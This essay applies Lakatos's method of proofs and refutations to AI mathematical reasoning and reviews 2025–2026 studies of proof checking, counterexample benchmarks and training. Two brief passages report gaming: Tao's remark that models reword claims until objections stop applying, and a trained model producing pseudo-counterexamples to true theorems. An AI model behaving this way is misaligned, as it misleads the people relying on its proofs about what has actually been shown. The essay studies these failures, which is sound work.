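# Lakatos's method of proofs and refutations as a model for AI reasoning, and its limits under formal verification

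## What Lakatos proposed and why it bears on AI reasoners

The method of proofs and refutations is Imre Lakatos's account of how mathematicians improve an argument after someone finds a counterexample, a case in which the argument or its conclusion fails. Lakatos (1922–1974) was a Hungarian-born philosopher of mathematics and science who taught at the London School of Economics. According to Lakatos, mathematicians usually respond to a counterexample by looking for the step that failed and changing the proof, the theorem or the meaning of its terms, rather than abandoning the work. AI systems now write many mathematical arguments, some of them faulty, which raises the question of whether they should revise their arguments in the same way.

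According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Lakatos was a committed Stalinist in postwar Hungary, and he remained one for a while even after the regime he had helped to build arrested him in 1950 and sent him to a prison camp. After his release he worked at a mathematics institute, where he translated the mathematician George Pólya's *How to Solve It* and first read the philosopher of science Karl Popper. He fled Hungary when Soviet forces crushed the 1956 uprising, and later wrote a doctoral thesis at Cambridge.

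*Proofs and Refutations* grew out of that thesis. It is a dialogue set in an imaginary classroom. A philosophy journal printed it in four parts in 1963–64, and it became a book in 1976, after Lakatos's death. The class discusses a conjecture (a statement proposed as true but not yet settled) about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. The conjecture is that the number of vertices (corners), minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is always 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher presents a proof that goes back to the French mathematician Cauchy, and the pupils attack it with one counterexample after another.

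Tanswell, Larvor and Rittberg report in *Kneebone and Lakatos* that Lakatos named Pólya, Popper and Hegel as the three "ideological sources" of his thesis. Pólya had written about how people actually solve problems. Popper held that science grows when people make bold guesses and seriously try to refute them. Hegel contributed the idea that concepts change in the course of an argument. Lakatos complained that both Hegel and Popper had exempted mathematics from their views, and he set out to apply those views to it.

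### Informal proof, formal proof and proof assistant

An informal proof is an argument in ordinary mathematical language whose steps rely on the reader's understanding. For example, any two even numbers can be written as 2m and 2n, where m and n are whole numbers. Their sum is 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), which is also twice a whole number and therefore even.

A formal proof is a proof in an exactly specified language, each step of which follows a fixed rule. The same theorem looks like this in the language Lean:

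```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (x y : ℤ) (hx : Even x) (hy : Even y) :
    Even (x + y) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hx
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hy
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

The first two lines state the theorem, which ZIB (2024), a Berlin research institute, uses to introduce beginners to Lean. The next two lines obtain an m with x = m + m and an n with y = n + n, because Lean's mathematical library defines "even" this way. The last line uses m + n as the number that gives x + y when added to itself, and calls a routine named `omega` to handle the arithmetic.

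The program that checks such text is also called Lean. Programs of this kind, including Isabelle and Mizar, are called proof assistants. If someone changes `m + n` in the last line to `m`, Lean rejects the proof, because x + y = m + m does not follow. If someone writes the placeholder `sorry` in place of the proof, Lean accepts the statement provisionally and flags the gap. A proof that passes with no such gaps is machine-checked.

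For the teacher in Lakatos's dialogue, a proof is a thought-experiment that splits the conjecture into "subconjectures". Lakatos did not think of this kind of informal proof as a formal proof with parts missing. It can be useful even if it fails, because people can attack each subconjecture separately. It is also closer than a formal proof to what mathematicians publish. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede describe mathematicians' proofs as often incomplete, full of tacit assumptions and dependent on what the community already knows.

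### Between checking and guessing

Lakatos wrote the dialogue *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963) against a philosophy he called formalism, which identifies mathematics with formal systems. A formal system has an exact language, a list of axioms and fixed rules for deriving theorems from them. Lakatos applied the label broadly, to the logicians who wanted to derive mathematics from logic (the logicists) and even to the intuitionists, who wanted to build it from mental constructions. He thought the mathematical study of formal systems was a powerful technique, but he objected to philosophers who took these systems for the whole of mathematics. On their view, Newton's calculus would not have counted as mathematics until later logicians formalized it. He compared them to an enthusiast for dissection who concludes that biology is the analysis of dead bodies.

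Lakatos argued that people working inside a formalized theory can discover things only by mechanical checking or lucky guessing. Mechanical checking can answer questions that a suitably programmed computer could settle in finite time, such as whether an alleged proof really is a proof. No such procedure exists for other questions, such as whether a given formula is a theorem of an undecidable theory (one for which no program can answer every question of that kind). For these, formalism offers only "unregimented insight and good fortune", a phrase Lakatos took from the philosopher W. V. Quine.

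Lakatos claimed that informal mathematics grows through "the incessant improvement of guesses by speculation and criticism", and that this improvement has a logic one can study and teach. He added that checking an informal proof is far from mechanical, because finding a mistake can take as much insight as finding the proof and sometimes takes decades.

The obvious objection to Lakatos is that he confused discovery with justification. On this view, how someone found a theorem is a matter for psychologists, and only the finished proof bears on whether the theorem is true. The objection seems right for formal proofs, because Lean checks a proof the same way regardless of its history. It is weaker for informal proofs. No check of an informal proof is final, and it matters to a careful reader whether a condition in the theorem is there because a particular step needs it or because the author added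 it only to exclude counterexamples.

### How AI systems argue in late 2026

A language model, an AI system trained to produce text, can write a proof in the prose of a mathematics paper, usually after long passages of trial reasoning in which it can revise earlier steps. Other systems work in formal languages such as Lean. *Turing Agent* (2026), for example, describes a group of cooperating AI agents that turn research mathematics into Lean statements and proofs. In an extreme case, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a proof of that conjecture about prime numbers, released in November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean with no readable paper.

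Many systems do both. For the results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, an internal model found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then formalized each one in Lean. The company's October release contained 722 papers on 372 open problems, but *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%. At that point, the rest had only written arguments.

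Written arguments can contain errors. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them because a single sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction used in the other two (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Leech and colleagues count another fourteen that needed repairs, and note that this is normal in frontier mathematics. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tested language models on 200 conjectures, and only 80 to 85% of the proofs and counterexamples from the first two rounds passed a review by another language model. Because that reviewer could also make mistakes, the true error rate could be higher or lower.

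A counterexample shows that an argument's premises, steps and conclusion cannot all stand as they are, but logic alone doesn't determine which of them to change. A model can offer a dozen fixes in a few minutes, and some will be bad in ways that are hard to see. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) gives a reason to expect this in *Mathematics in the age of AI*. He writes that generative AI optimizes for the appearance of a satisfactory output, and is therefore unusually good at finding the gap between a measure and the thing it measures. If the only instruction is to answer the objection, a model succeeds by rewording its claim until the objection no longer applies.

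Many AI systems already revise their work in a loop. *Thinking Machines* (2025) surveys designs in which a model writes a draft, criticizes it and tries again. But the loop only determines when the model revises, so it also needs a rule for telling better revisions from worse ones. Lakatos was looking for roughly this kind of rule.

Working in Lean removes some of the difficulty, since the system can keep the theorem fixed and try proofs until one passes. But if the theorem is false, searching won't find a proof, and a person or a model has to choose a new statement.

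### Did mathematics grow this way, and should anyone copy it?

Three claims are easy to confuse here: that mathematics grew by proofs and refutations, that people ought to reason this way, and that machines ought to. Evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

The historical claim is the weakest as Lakatos presented it. He called the dialogue a "rationally reconstructed" history and put the real history in the footnotes. In one footnote he concedes that a pupil's statement is historically false and jokes that "actual history is frequently a caricature of its rational reconstructions." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that another passage contains an invented quotation from Galileo. A single case about polyhedra cannot support a claim about the whole subject, and later readers who looked for refutations elsewhere in the history of mathematics found few, and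 hardly any in the twentieth century.

Lakatos did offer a way to draw advice from history. In his later work on science, he held that a theory of rationality gains support if it can show that the history of science was mostly rational. If mathematicians did well by repairing failed proofs, that is some reason to repair them. The reason is limited because mathematicians might have done even better with another method, and because a history gives weaker support when the philosopher has tidied it up beforehand.

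A computer can represent Lakatos's method. *Trial and error mathematics* (2018) describes earlier work that turned his classroom dialogue into a formal game between a Proponent and an Opponent, in which raising a counterexample or excluding a case is a legal move. The method can therefore be programmed, but that doesn't show that AI reasoners should use it. A mathematician who has spent three years on a proof has good reason to salvage it. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result in the October release took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. When an attempt takes so little computing, an AI may do better to discard a failed argument and start again. That depends on how much it can learn from the failed proof, which researchers can test.

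Tanswell and Berg (2025) raise a more basic doubt in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*. They argue that proofs generated by language models can never give properly mathematical justification, however reliable the models become, and that neither computer verification nor human checking supplies it. If they are right, nobody should treat a model's revised proof as settling a theorem in the way a mathematician's proof does. Some revisions could still be better than others, however, and a model whose drafts go to a human critic would still need to be able to improve them.

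### Four tests of a good revision

An appendix to *Proofs and Refutations* sets out the method as a list of stages, from the first conjecture to the improved theorem. For judging the result, Lakatos's treatment of the polyhedra, together with his later standards for scientific theories, suggests four things to ask of any revised argument:

1. The reviser has located the fault, meaning the particular step or assumption that the counterexample breaks.
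2. The new claim keeps as much of the old content as possible.
3. Where a word has changed its meaning, the reviser declares the change.
4. The new claim is better supported than the old one was.

For example, somebody might claim that the sum of two prime numbers is always even. The proof has two steps: every prime is odd, and the sum of two odd numbers is even. Then somebody else points out that 2 + 3 = 5.

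The fault is in "every prime is odd", since 2 is a prime, and the other step is fine. Knowing which step is false matters for the repair, and even more when other results depend on the argument. OpenAI could withdraw three papers and leave the other 719 up because it knew where the sign error was and what depended on it.

The claim that the sum of two primes is even can be repaired in several ways. "The sum of two primes greater than 100 is even" is true, but it needlessly excludes 3 + 5 and many other valid cases. "The sum of two odd primes is even" is much better, since it turns the failed step into a condition, but it still excludes 2 + 2 = 4, which satisfied the original claim. "The sum of two primes is even unless exactly one of them is 2" restores that case. The worst repair is "two primes whose sum is even have an even sum", which can have no counterexample because it has no content.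 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to the same danger for the theorem about polyhedra, which one can restrict step by step until it covers only the solids that satisfy the formula.

A reviser might instead keep the original sentence and start using "prime" to mean "odd prime". Doing this without saying so is a mistake, because ordinary logic assumes that words keep their meaning through an argument, and a reader who still uses the old meaning will apply the theorem to 2 and get a false result. The new meaning is acceptable in itself. Lakatos thought that some of the best mathematics comes from changing concepts in response to counterexamples, and this is the Hegelian strand in his work.

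Support is the hardest of the four to judge. The claim "the sum of two primes is even, except for 2 + 3" answers the objection but has no other support, and 2 + 5 refutes it. The version about odd primes has a proof that avoids the faulty step. That proof never uses the fact that the numbers are prime, so it establishes the more general result that the sum of any two odd numbers is even.

This last point resembles the standard Lakatos later set for science, that a new theory should predict something its predecessor did not, and that some of those predictions should turn out true. The parallel is loose because mathematics doesn't have experiments in the same way. The closest equivalent is a new claim that covers cases nobody had in mind when making it, and that holds up when someone checks them.

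The tests can conflict. A narrow claim is easier to support than a broad one, and no fixed rule determines how much breadth to give up for better support. This hardly matters in the primes example, because the revised claim can keep nearly all of the original and still be proved. In research, the reviser often has to choose between a modest theorem with a proof and a more interesting conjecture without one. It is reasonable to publish both as long as the reader can tell which one has been proved.

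## Splitting an argument into lemmas and sorting counterexamples

A reviser can find the faulty step in an argument only if the steps are laid out separately. Lakatos's class separates the steps in a proof of the conjecture about polyhedra, and needs several attempts to state one of them precisely.

### Euler's conjecture and Cauchy's proof

Leonhard Euler came to the conjecture in 1750 while trying to classify polyhedra. Polygons are easy to classify by their number of sides, but the number of faces is not enough to classify polyhedra, because a cube and a pyramid on a five-sided base both have six. As Lakatos recounts, Euler therefore counted vertices and edges too, and had to introduce a new term for the edges. He noticed that V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces, and checked this on prisms, pyramids and other solids.

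In the Teacher's version of Cauchy's 1811 proof, one imagines that the polyhedron is hollow and that its surface is thin rubber.

1. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on a blackboard. The edges may bend, but V and E stay the same and F falls by one. The total V − E + F is therefore 2 for the polyhedron exactly when it is 1 for the flat network.
2. Draw diagonals across the flat faces until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
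3. Remove the triangles one at a time until one is left. Each removal takes away either one face and one edge, or one face, two edges and one vertex. The total stays the same in both cases.

The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Since steps 2 and 3 never changed the total, the flat network also had 1, and the polyhedron had 2. For the cube, the numbers are:

| Stage | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
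| Whole cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| One face removed, the rest flattened | 8 | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| Five diagonals drawn | 8 | 17 | 10 | 1 |
| Nine triangles removed | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Three pupils object, each to a different step, and the Teacher cheerfully admits that he isn't sure of any of them. The pupil Alpha complains that the class is now worse off, with three conjectures instead of one. The Teacher considers this split the point of the proof, because each smaller conjecture, or lemma, gives critics something new to test. Besides looking for a polyhedron with the wrong total, they can now look for a polyhedron that won't flatten, a diagonal that doesn't cut its face in two, or a triangle that comes away in some third way. The split also turns a question about solids into one about rubber sheets, where mathematicians may know other useful things.

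Currie (1979), in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*, adds that besides the conjecture and the lemmas, a counterexample can refute an informal proof's guess that the lemmas together imply the conjecture. This guess can be wrong even if every lemma is true.

### Three versions of the third lemma

Gamma, the pupil who doubts the third step, refutes it with the cube itself. He removes a triangle from the middle of the network. One face disappears, but its edges and vertices all stay because they also belong to neighbouring triangles. The total drops from 8 − 17 + 10 = 1 to 8 − 17 + 9 = 0. So removing a triangle does not always follow one of the two patterns.

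The cube still satisfies Euler's formula, so only the proof needs fixing. The Teacher changes "any triangle" to "any boundary triangle" and calls this a trifling observation. But according to Lakatos, Euler abandoned a proof of his own when he saw a similar difficulty, because he missed the small correction that the Swiss mathematician Simon Lhuilier later supplied.

Gamma refutes the second version by removing triangles from the same cube in a carefully chosen order. After the first seven are removed, the remaining three have 6 vertices, 8 edges and 3 faces, so V − E + F is still 1. The eighth triangle shares an edge with one of the other two and touches the other only at a corner. It is on the boundary, but removing it takes away two edges, one face and no vertex. This leaves two separate triangles, with V − E + F = 6 − 6 + 2 = 2.

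The Teacher refuses to claim that by "boundary triangle" he had meant one whose removal keeps the network in one piece, because honesty forbids "surreptitious changes" of position through sentences that begin with "I meant". He is right, because if he had quietly redefined the term, Gamma's example would look like a misreading and nobody would record that the second version was false.

The Teacher's third version is to remove the triangles in such a way that V − E + F does not change. Kappa, the class sceptic, points out that this makes the result trivially true. The Teacher then restates the lemma: the triangles can be numbered so that removing them in that order leaves V − E + F unchanged until the last one. This version could be false, because there might be a network with no such order.

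But Kappa has a better objection. In the first version, the reader could remove triangles in any order, and in the second, boundary triangles in any order. The third requires a particular order but gives no way to find it and no reason why one should exist. The lemmas are now more accurate, but the reader can no longer carry out the third step. Kappa adds that the first two versions at least looked true, while the new one doesn't even look plausible. The Teacher answers that plausible claims are often refuted quickly, and that a complicated claim that has survived criticism may be the true one.

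The Teacher's lemma is true for every polyhedron that can be flattened. Lakatos credits the first proof to H. Reichardt in 1941, 130 years after Cauchy, who had thought it trivial to find a suitable triangle at each stage. Kappa's objection was still reasonable. The Teacher had found the fault and declared the change, but he had not proved his new lemma, and a reader of the patched argument needed to know that.

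### Local and global counterexamples

The Teacher calls a case that refutes a lemma a local counterexample and a case that refutes the main conjecture a global one. Some cases are both. Gamma's two ways of taking the cube apart are only local, because they expose a flaw in the proof without refuting the conjecture.

Alpha's counterexample, a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, is both local and global. The outer and inner surfaces each have 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, so the total is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. This refutes the conjecture unless one denies that the solid is a polyhedron, as another pupil does. It also refutes the first lemma, because the solid cannot be stretched flat after removing any one face. Lhuilier published the example in 1812–13 after seeing crystals enclosed in other, translucent crystals in a friend's mineral collection.

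A global-only counterexample refutes the conjecture even though every listed lemma holds. The dialogue's example is a cylinder, which counts only if one accepts it as a polyhedron with 3 faces, 2 edges and no vertices. Such a counterexample shows that the listed lemmas don't imply the conjecture, so either an inference is invalid or the proof relies on a hidden lemma, an assumption that nobody wrote down.

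| Kind | Example | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Local only | A triangle taken from the middle of the cube's network | Keep the conjecture and replace the lemma with one that survives the case |
| Local and global | The nested cubes | Change the conjecture, using the failed lemma to work out where it holds |
| Global only | The cylinder | Find the missing assumption or the bad inference, add it to the list, then proceed as for "local and global" |

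Treating one kind of counterexample as another can narrow a theorem needlessly. After Gamma's first example, the Teacher could have kept the false lemma and restricted the theorem to polyhedra for which the lemma holds. Lakatos points out that the theorem would then have covered only the tetrahedron, the solid with four triangular faces.

Whether a counterexample is local, global or both depends on which lemmas the author has written down. In the earlier argument that the sum of two primes is always even, the lemmas were that every prime is odd and that two odd numbers have an even sum. The case 2 + 3 is both local and global, because it breaks the first lemma and the conclusion. The case 2 + 2 is local only, because it breaks the first lemma but its sum is even. If the author had written just "two odd numbers have an even sum, so two primes have an even sum," the only stated lemma would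 be true, and 2 + 3 would be global only.

### Numbering the steps

An AI reasoner can apply this by giving every step a number and stating which earlier steps it uses. Cauchy's proof might look like this:

1. If one removes a face from a polyhedron, the rest can be stretched flat without tearing. (Uses nothing earlier.)
2. In the flat network, a diagonal across a face adds exactly one edge and one face. (Uses 1.)
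3. The resulting triangles can be removed in an order that leaves V − E + F unchanged until one triangle remains. (Uses 1 and 2.)
4. One triangle has V − E + F = 1. (Uses nothing earlier.)
5. Therefore V − E + F = 2 for the polyhedron. (Uses 1 to 4.)

Given a possible counterexample, the reasoner checks whether each listed step fails for that case, and then whether the conclusion does. These answers determine the kind of counterexample. The reasoner should also name any step that fails and explain why, for example "the nested cubes break step 1, because the surface won't lie flat whichever face one removes." This diagnoses the written argument, whether or not the model relied on those steps to reach its answer.

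The list of earlier steps matters because errors spread. For the nested cubes, step 5 is false only because step 1 is, so patching step 5 directly would leave the original error in place. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) separates a step's own error from an "accumulation error", where the step is sound in itself but rests on a false one. In the study, language models picked out the earlier steps that each step of a maths solution needs, then judged the step's logic against only those. This identified errors 6 to 16 percentage points more accurately than judging each step against everything before it.

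A verdict on the whole proof discards much of this information. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), people labelled 1,860 steps in 200 solutions written by language models and judged 58% correct. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely right. A reviser told only that the other 68 were wrong would not know which steps to keep. *FaithSieve* (2026) accordingly scores a checker separately on whether it can tell that a proof is wrong and whether it can identify the first wrong step. A checker could do quite well on the first score just by tending to reject proofs.

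When Gamma says he dislikes the third lemma, the Teacher replies that "suspicion is not criticism", though he agrees that a counterexample is criticism. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) gives an AI checker much the same rule. The checker may call a step flawed only if it can exhibit the flaw, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem. If it only fails to justify the step, the step stays open. The checker writes out each step in detail, splits any step that contains several leaps, and lists what each step takes from the proof itself, from outside theorems and from routine background knowledge.

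Sun tried this on 21 research-level proofs, of which 11 were valid. The checker rejected all 10 invalid proofs and accepted 8 of the valid ones. A simpler version that read the proof sentence by sentence rejected 9 invalid proofs and accepted 9 valid ones, for the same total of 18 correct. So the extra bookkeeping made the checker stricter, but this small test doesn't show that it made the checker more accurate.

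*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for splitting. In its method, a model rewrites a proof as separate modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model then checks each module, assuming that any others it depends on are correct. On 16 research-level proofs in which expert referees had found 24 errors, one run of this method found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% when the same model read the whole proof at once, with about the same share of false alarms. In 100 research papers whose authors had later acknowledged a mistake, both methods missed about 40% of the known errors after eight runs. That test used a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, and stronger ones may miss fewer.

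### Vague and merged steps

Suppose Cauchy had written: "Flatten the polyhedron, cut it into triangles and remove them suitably. The total never changes." The nested cubes would still refute his conclusion, but readers couldn't tell which of the three operations had failed. The word "suitably" also lets the author dismiss any order of removal that fails as unsuitable, which has the same effect as saying "I meant" after a counterexample, except that the excuse is prepared in advance.

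A lemma can also be stated separately and still be stated wrongly. When the class meets a polyhedron with a ring-shaped face, the pupil Beta blames the second step and says that its lemma is "all faces are triangular". But the cube breaks that lemma too, and the proof works for the cube. The ring-shaped face actually breaks the lemma that a diagonal always cuts a face into two pieces, since a cut from the ring's inner edge to its outer edge leaves it in one piece. If the class had accepted Beta's diagnosis, it would have excluded cubes from a theorem that is true of them.

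Barkallah and colleagues describe a similar slip in a model's solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The model had shown that a certain set of numbers could not contain both *d* and −*d*. Later it used this result as if it had shown that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The second claim is stronger, since the set {1, −2} satisfies the first but not the second. This is easy to miss in a long proof, but the checker caught it because the module for the later step included the earlier result in its original wording.

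Some faults lie in a step that the proof leaves out. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes a proof in which a model correctly showed that it could smooth a surface near each of its corners. The model then moved each of these small regions into a standard position, but never checked that the moves agreed where the regions overlapped. Numbering the steps would have exposed the gap only if the list had included the claim that the pieces fit together. Currie's extra target, the claim that the lemmas jointly imply the conclusion, should therefore be listed separately.

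No one can spell out everything a proof uses. Alpha remarks that Cauchy's proof also uses the fact that triangles have three edges, which nobody wants on the list. But authors and checkers will disagree about what is too obvious to state. One of the proofs that Sun's checker wrongly rejected inverted the numbers on the diagonal of a matrix. The stated conditions allowed some of those numbers to be zero, but specialists take it for granted that they are positive in such problems. Sun counts the objection as pedantry. In Lakatos's terms, the checker had found a legitimate local counterexample to the step as written, and stating the convention repairs the step.

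Once the reasoner knows which step fails, it should ask whether the proof needs that step. In a footnote, Lakatos observes that even the Teacher's final version of the third lemma is stronger than necessary. The proof needs only that V − E + F = 1 for the triangulated network, and removing triangles in a good order is only one way to show this. *Thinking Like a Mathematician* (2026) reports that AI systems can get stuck proving one correct result after another to support a step that the original problem doesn't require. In one case, an AI workflow was trying to modify a family of maps so that their opposite edges agreed. A search for counterexamples found maps for which any common modification left at least one of them too steep. Instead of trying another modification, the workflow went back to the original problem, found that a much weaker kind of agreement was enough, and dropped the stronger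 requirement.

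## Searching for counterexamples with AI systems

Under the Teacher's rule that suspicion is not criticism, a critic has to produce a case in which the claim fails. This suits AI critics because people can check the case without trusting the model that proposed it. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025), by Sinha, Goel and colleagues, describes a counterexample in general terms as an object that meets a claim's conditions but not its conclusion. Finding one can mean searching a huge range of candidates, nearly all of which may fit the claim, whereas checking one means testing a single object.

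Another of Euler's conjectures shows the difference. He thought that no fifth power could be the sum of two, three or four smaller fifth powers. Almost two centuries later, in 1966, Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found by computer that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, which anyone with a calculator can confirm in a minute.

Checking isn't always this easy. If the counterexample is a function or an infinite space, showing that it has the required properties may take a proof. If the claim is that some quantity grows slowly, no single case can refute it. Researchers who test AI systems on counterexamples therefore have to decide how to check the answers, and their results depend a good deal on that choice.

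### Statements from textbooks

Li, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *One Example Shown, Many Concepts Known!*, built the COUNTERMATH benchmark from 1,216 statements in Chinese textbooks of counterexamples in algebra, topology, real analysis and functional analysis. A model has to decide whether each statement is true, ideally by giving an example that settles it. The main score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and weights true and false statements equally, so a model gains little by calling everything true. OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest, at 60.1.

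That score covers only the verdict, which a model can get right from memory or by luck. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o pick out any examples in the answers and compare them with the textbook's. o1-preview used examples in 55.8% of its answers, and GPT-4o judged 39.8% of its examples fully consistent with the textbook. Qwen2.5-Math-72B used examples in 76.6% of its answers but scored only 41.8 for its verdicts, so producing examples is evidently not enough if they don't bear on the statement.

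Newer models do much better on the verdicts. *INSPIRE* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) reports verdict scores of 80.4 for Gemini 3 Pro, 74.2 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 73.5 for DeepSeek-R1, and stronger models have come out since. Gemini 3 Pro's examples fully matched the textbook's only 45.6% of the time, but matching rates from the two studies can't be compared to tell whether examples have improved more slowly than verdicts. Qwen2.5-Math-72B's rate is 38.9% in the first study and 21.5% in the second, although its verdict score hardly differs between them. A model can also find a valid counterexample that the textbook didn't use, so judging the quality of the examples would require testing whether they work.

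### Inputs that break a program

Computer programs make this test easy. Sinha and colleagues collected 324 wrong programs submitted to the programming contest site Codeforces. The model sees the problem and a wrong program, and must write a script that prints an input on which the program fails. The researchers then run the wrong program and a correct one on that input. The model succeeds if the input obeys the rules of the problem and the two outputs differ.

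The researchers deliberately made the task hard. They preferred programs that had passed all the official tests before another contestant found a fault, and they removed 58 problems where random inputs were enough to expose the error. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best model in the study, broke fewer than 9% of the programs. Judging by its contest rating, it could have solved about 48% of the same problems from scratch. The comparison is a little harsh, since the researchers had picked unusually subtle errors and only estimated the 48%. Still, the large gap suggests that a model that can write a correct solution isn't necessarily good at finding the errors in someone else's.

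Showing the models a correct solution hardly helped. o3-mini's success rate rose from 8.6% to 9.3%, and DeepSeek-R1's fell slightly. The solution helped more when the models could run it. In one version of the test, the model wrote a program that generated random inputs and looked for one on which the faulty program and a reference program gave different answers. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 4.0% of the time when it had to write the reference program itself, and 15.1% of the time, the highest rate in the study, when the correct solution was the reference. Many of the searches without the correct solution failed because the model's reference program was wrong. So a reliable check is useful during the search as well as after it, because it lets a model with little insight try many candidates and keep the one that works.

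These figures are from February 2025, and models have become far better at programming since then, so the 9% does not measure what current models can do.

A counterexample may also be less useful for repair than a diagnosis of the fault. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes experiments in which one model reviews a program and another revises it. In ten of twelve settings, a verdict with a diagnosis led to better revisions than a verdict with a counterexample. Adding the counterexample to the diagnosis brought no consistent benefit. One reason may be that the reviewers often supplied no counterexample, one in 27% of its reviews and the other in 51%. But the result also fits Lakatos's view of repair, since a failing input proves that the program has a fault but the reviser still has to work out where it is.

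### Deleting a hypothesis

Training a model to find counterexamples requires a large supply of false statements. In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) make them from true theorems. They delete one of the hypotheses (the conditions under which the theorem holds) from a theorem in Lean, then ask for an object that satisfies the remaining hypotheses but not the conclusion.

By deleting a hypothesis from a theorem and searching for a counterexample, a model can learn whether the hypothesis is necessary. For example, if *p* and *q* are both prime and both odd, then *p* + *q* is even. If "*p* is odd" is deleted, 2 + 3 = 5 is a counterexample, so that hypothesis is necessary. If "*p* is prime" is deleted instead, no counterexample exists, because the sum of any two odd numbers is even. Deleting a hypothesis therefore produces only a candidate task, since what remains may still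 be a theorem.

Any counterexample must violate the deleted hypothesis, because the original theorem guarantees the conclusion whenever all its hypotheses hold. Some step in any correct proof of that theorem must also fail for the counterexample. That step must rely on the deleted hypothesis, since the steps that follow from the remaining hypotheses alone still hold. The exercise is therefore practice in finding out what each condition, and each lemma that uses it, is for. It is easier than the task Lakatos's pupils faced, because the person who set it already knows which condition is missing.

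One of the paper's examples concerns a sequence of whole numbers in which, from the fifth term on, x(n) = x(n−1) − x(n−2) + x(n−3) − x(n−4). In the theorem, x(10) = −267, x(11) = 211 and x(12) = 375, so x(14) = x(13) − 375 + 211 + 267 = x(13) + 103. The theorem is that if x(13) is not 420, x(14) is not 523. Without the condition on x(13), a counterexample needs x(14) = 523, so x(13) must be 420, the value the condition excluded.

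In an earlier draft of the paper, the task for this example mistakenly required a sequence with x(14) different from 523. A model supplied one with x(14) = 0, which agrees with the theorem's conclusion and so does not refute it. Lean would still have accepted a correct proof that this sequence met the stated target, because Lean checks only whether a proof establishes the target it is given. The October 2026 version corrects the mistake.

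The training uses two fairly small models. One proposes a counterexample in ordinary language, and the other writes a Lean proof that it works. Most attempts at a full proof fail, so the researchers added a smaller reward for proving that the proposed object violates the deleted hypothesis, as any real counterexample must. The models solved about 49% of the validation tasks on the first try with this reward and 43% without it.

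The researchers generated 575,000 tasks and kept 3,000 of them for validation. After further training, the pair solved 49.8% of the validation tasks on the first try, against 25.4% for the best existing prover. On 1,058 COUNTERMATH problems translated into Lean, the pair solved 222 on the first try and 302 within nine tries, compared with 127 and 224 for the strongest rival. DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, solved 61 on the first try. Some of the translated problems were faulty, so each system solved a somewhat higher share of the solvable problems than these counts suggest.

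Most of the improvement came from training the prover, the model that writes the proofs. On the validation tasks, training only the proposer raised the success rate from 26.2% to 30.9%, while training only the prover raised it to 47.2%. Requiring a Lean proof makes each success trustworthy, but a model that finds the right example and can't prove that it works gets no credit. This may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1 did well on the COUNTERMATH verdicts and poorly here.

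### Counterexamples to true theorems

Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, also delete hypotheses, but they check the answers with short Python programs instead of Lean. Each program tests whether a proposed object satisfies the remaining hypotheses but not the conclusion, usually in about an eighth of a second. The programs use shortcuts that would not be valid for every possible object, so one researcher checked 177 of the results by hand and agreed with 97.7% of them. Training raised a small model's success rate on 201 false statements from 30% to 50%. Six commercial models scored between 42% and 58%.

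The first stage of training taught the model to imitate correct counterexamples. The researchers then showed it 347 true theorems. Before the training, it had recognized 27% of them as true and had mostly failed to reach a verdict on the others, but afterwards it recognized none. When the researchers asked it directly whether each theorem was true or false, it called 70% of them false.

One of these theorems states that, under suitable assumptions about convergence, the limit of a sequence of continuous functions is continuous. The model answered with the functions x, x², x³ and so on, between 0 and 1. Their limit is 0 everywhere except at x = 1, where it is 1. This famous example isn't a counterexample to the theorem, because the sequence doesn't converge in the way the theorem requires. The model had trained only on false statements, and had learned to produce something that looked like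 a counterexample whatever the question was.

The researchers repaired this with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers and receives rewards for good ones. A reward given only for negating the conclusion raised recognition of true theorems to 65%. A reward with partial credit for meeting some of the hypotheses raised it to only 34%, though both versions found about the same number of real counterexamples. Under the second scheme, a bad counterexample received a higher reward than a response stating that the model couldn't find one. The extra reward in *Learning to Disprove* works differently, and a separate test on true theorems would be needed to show whether it has a similar drawback.

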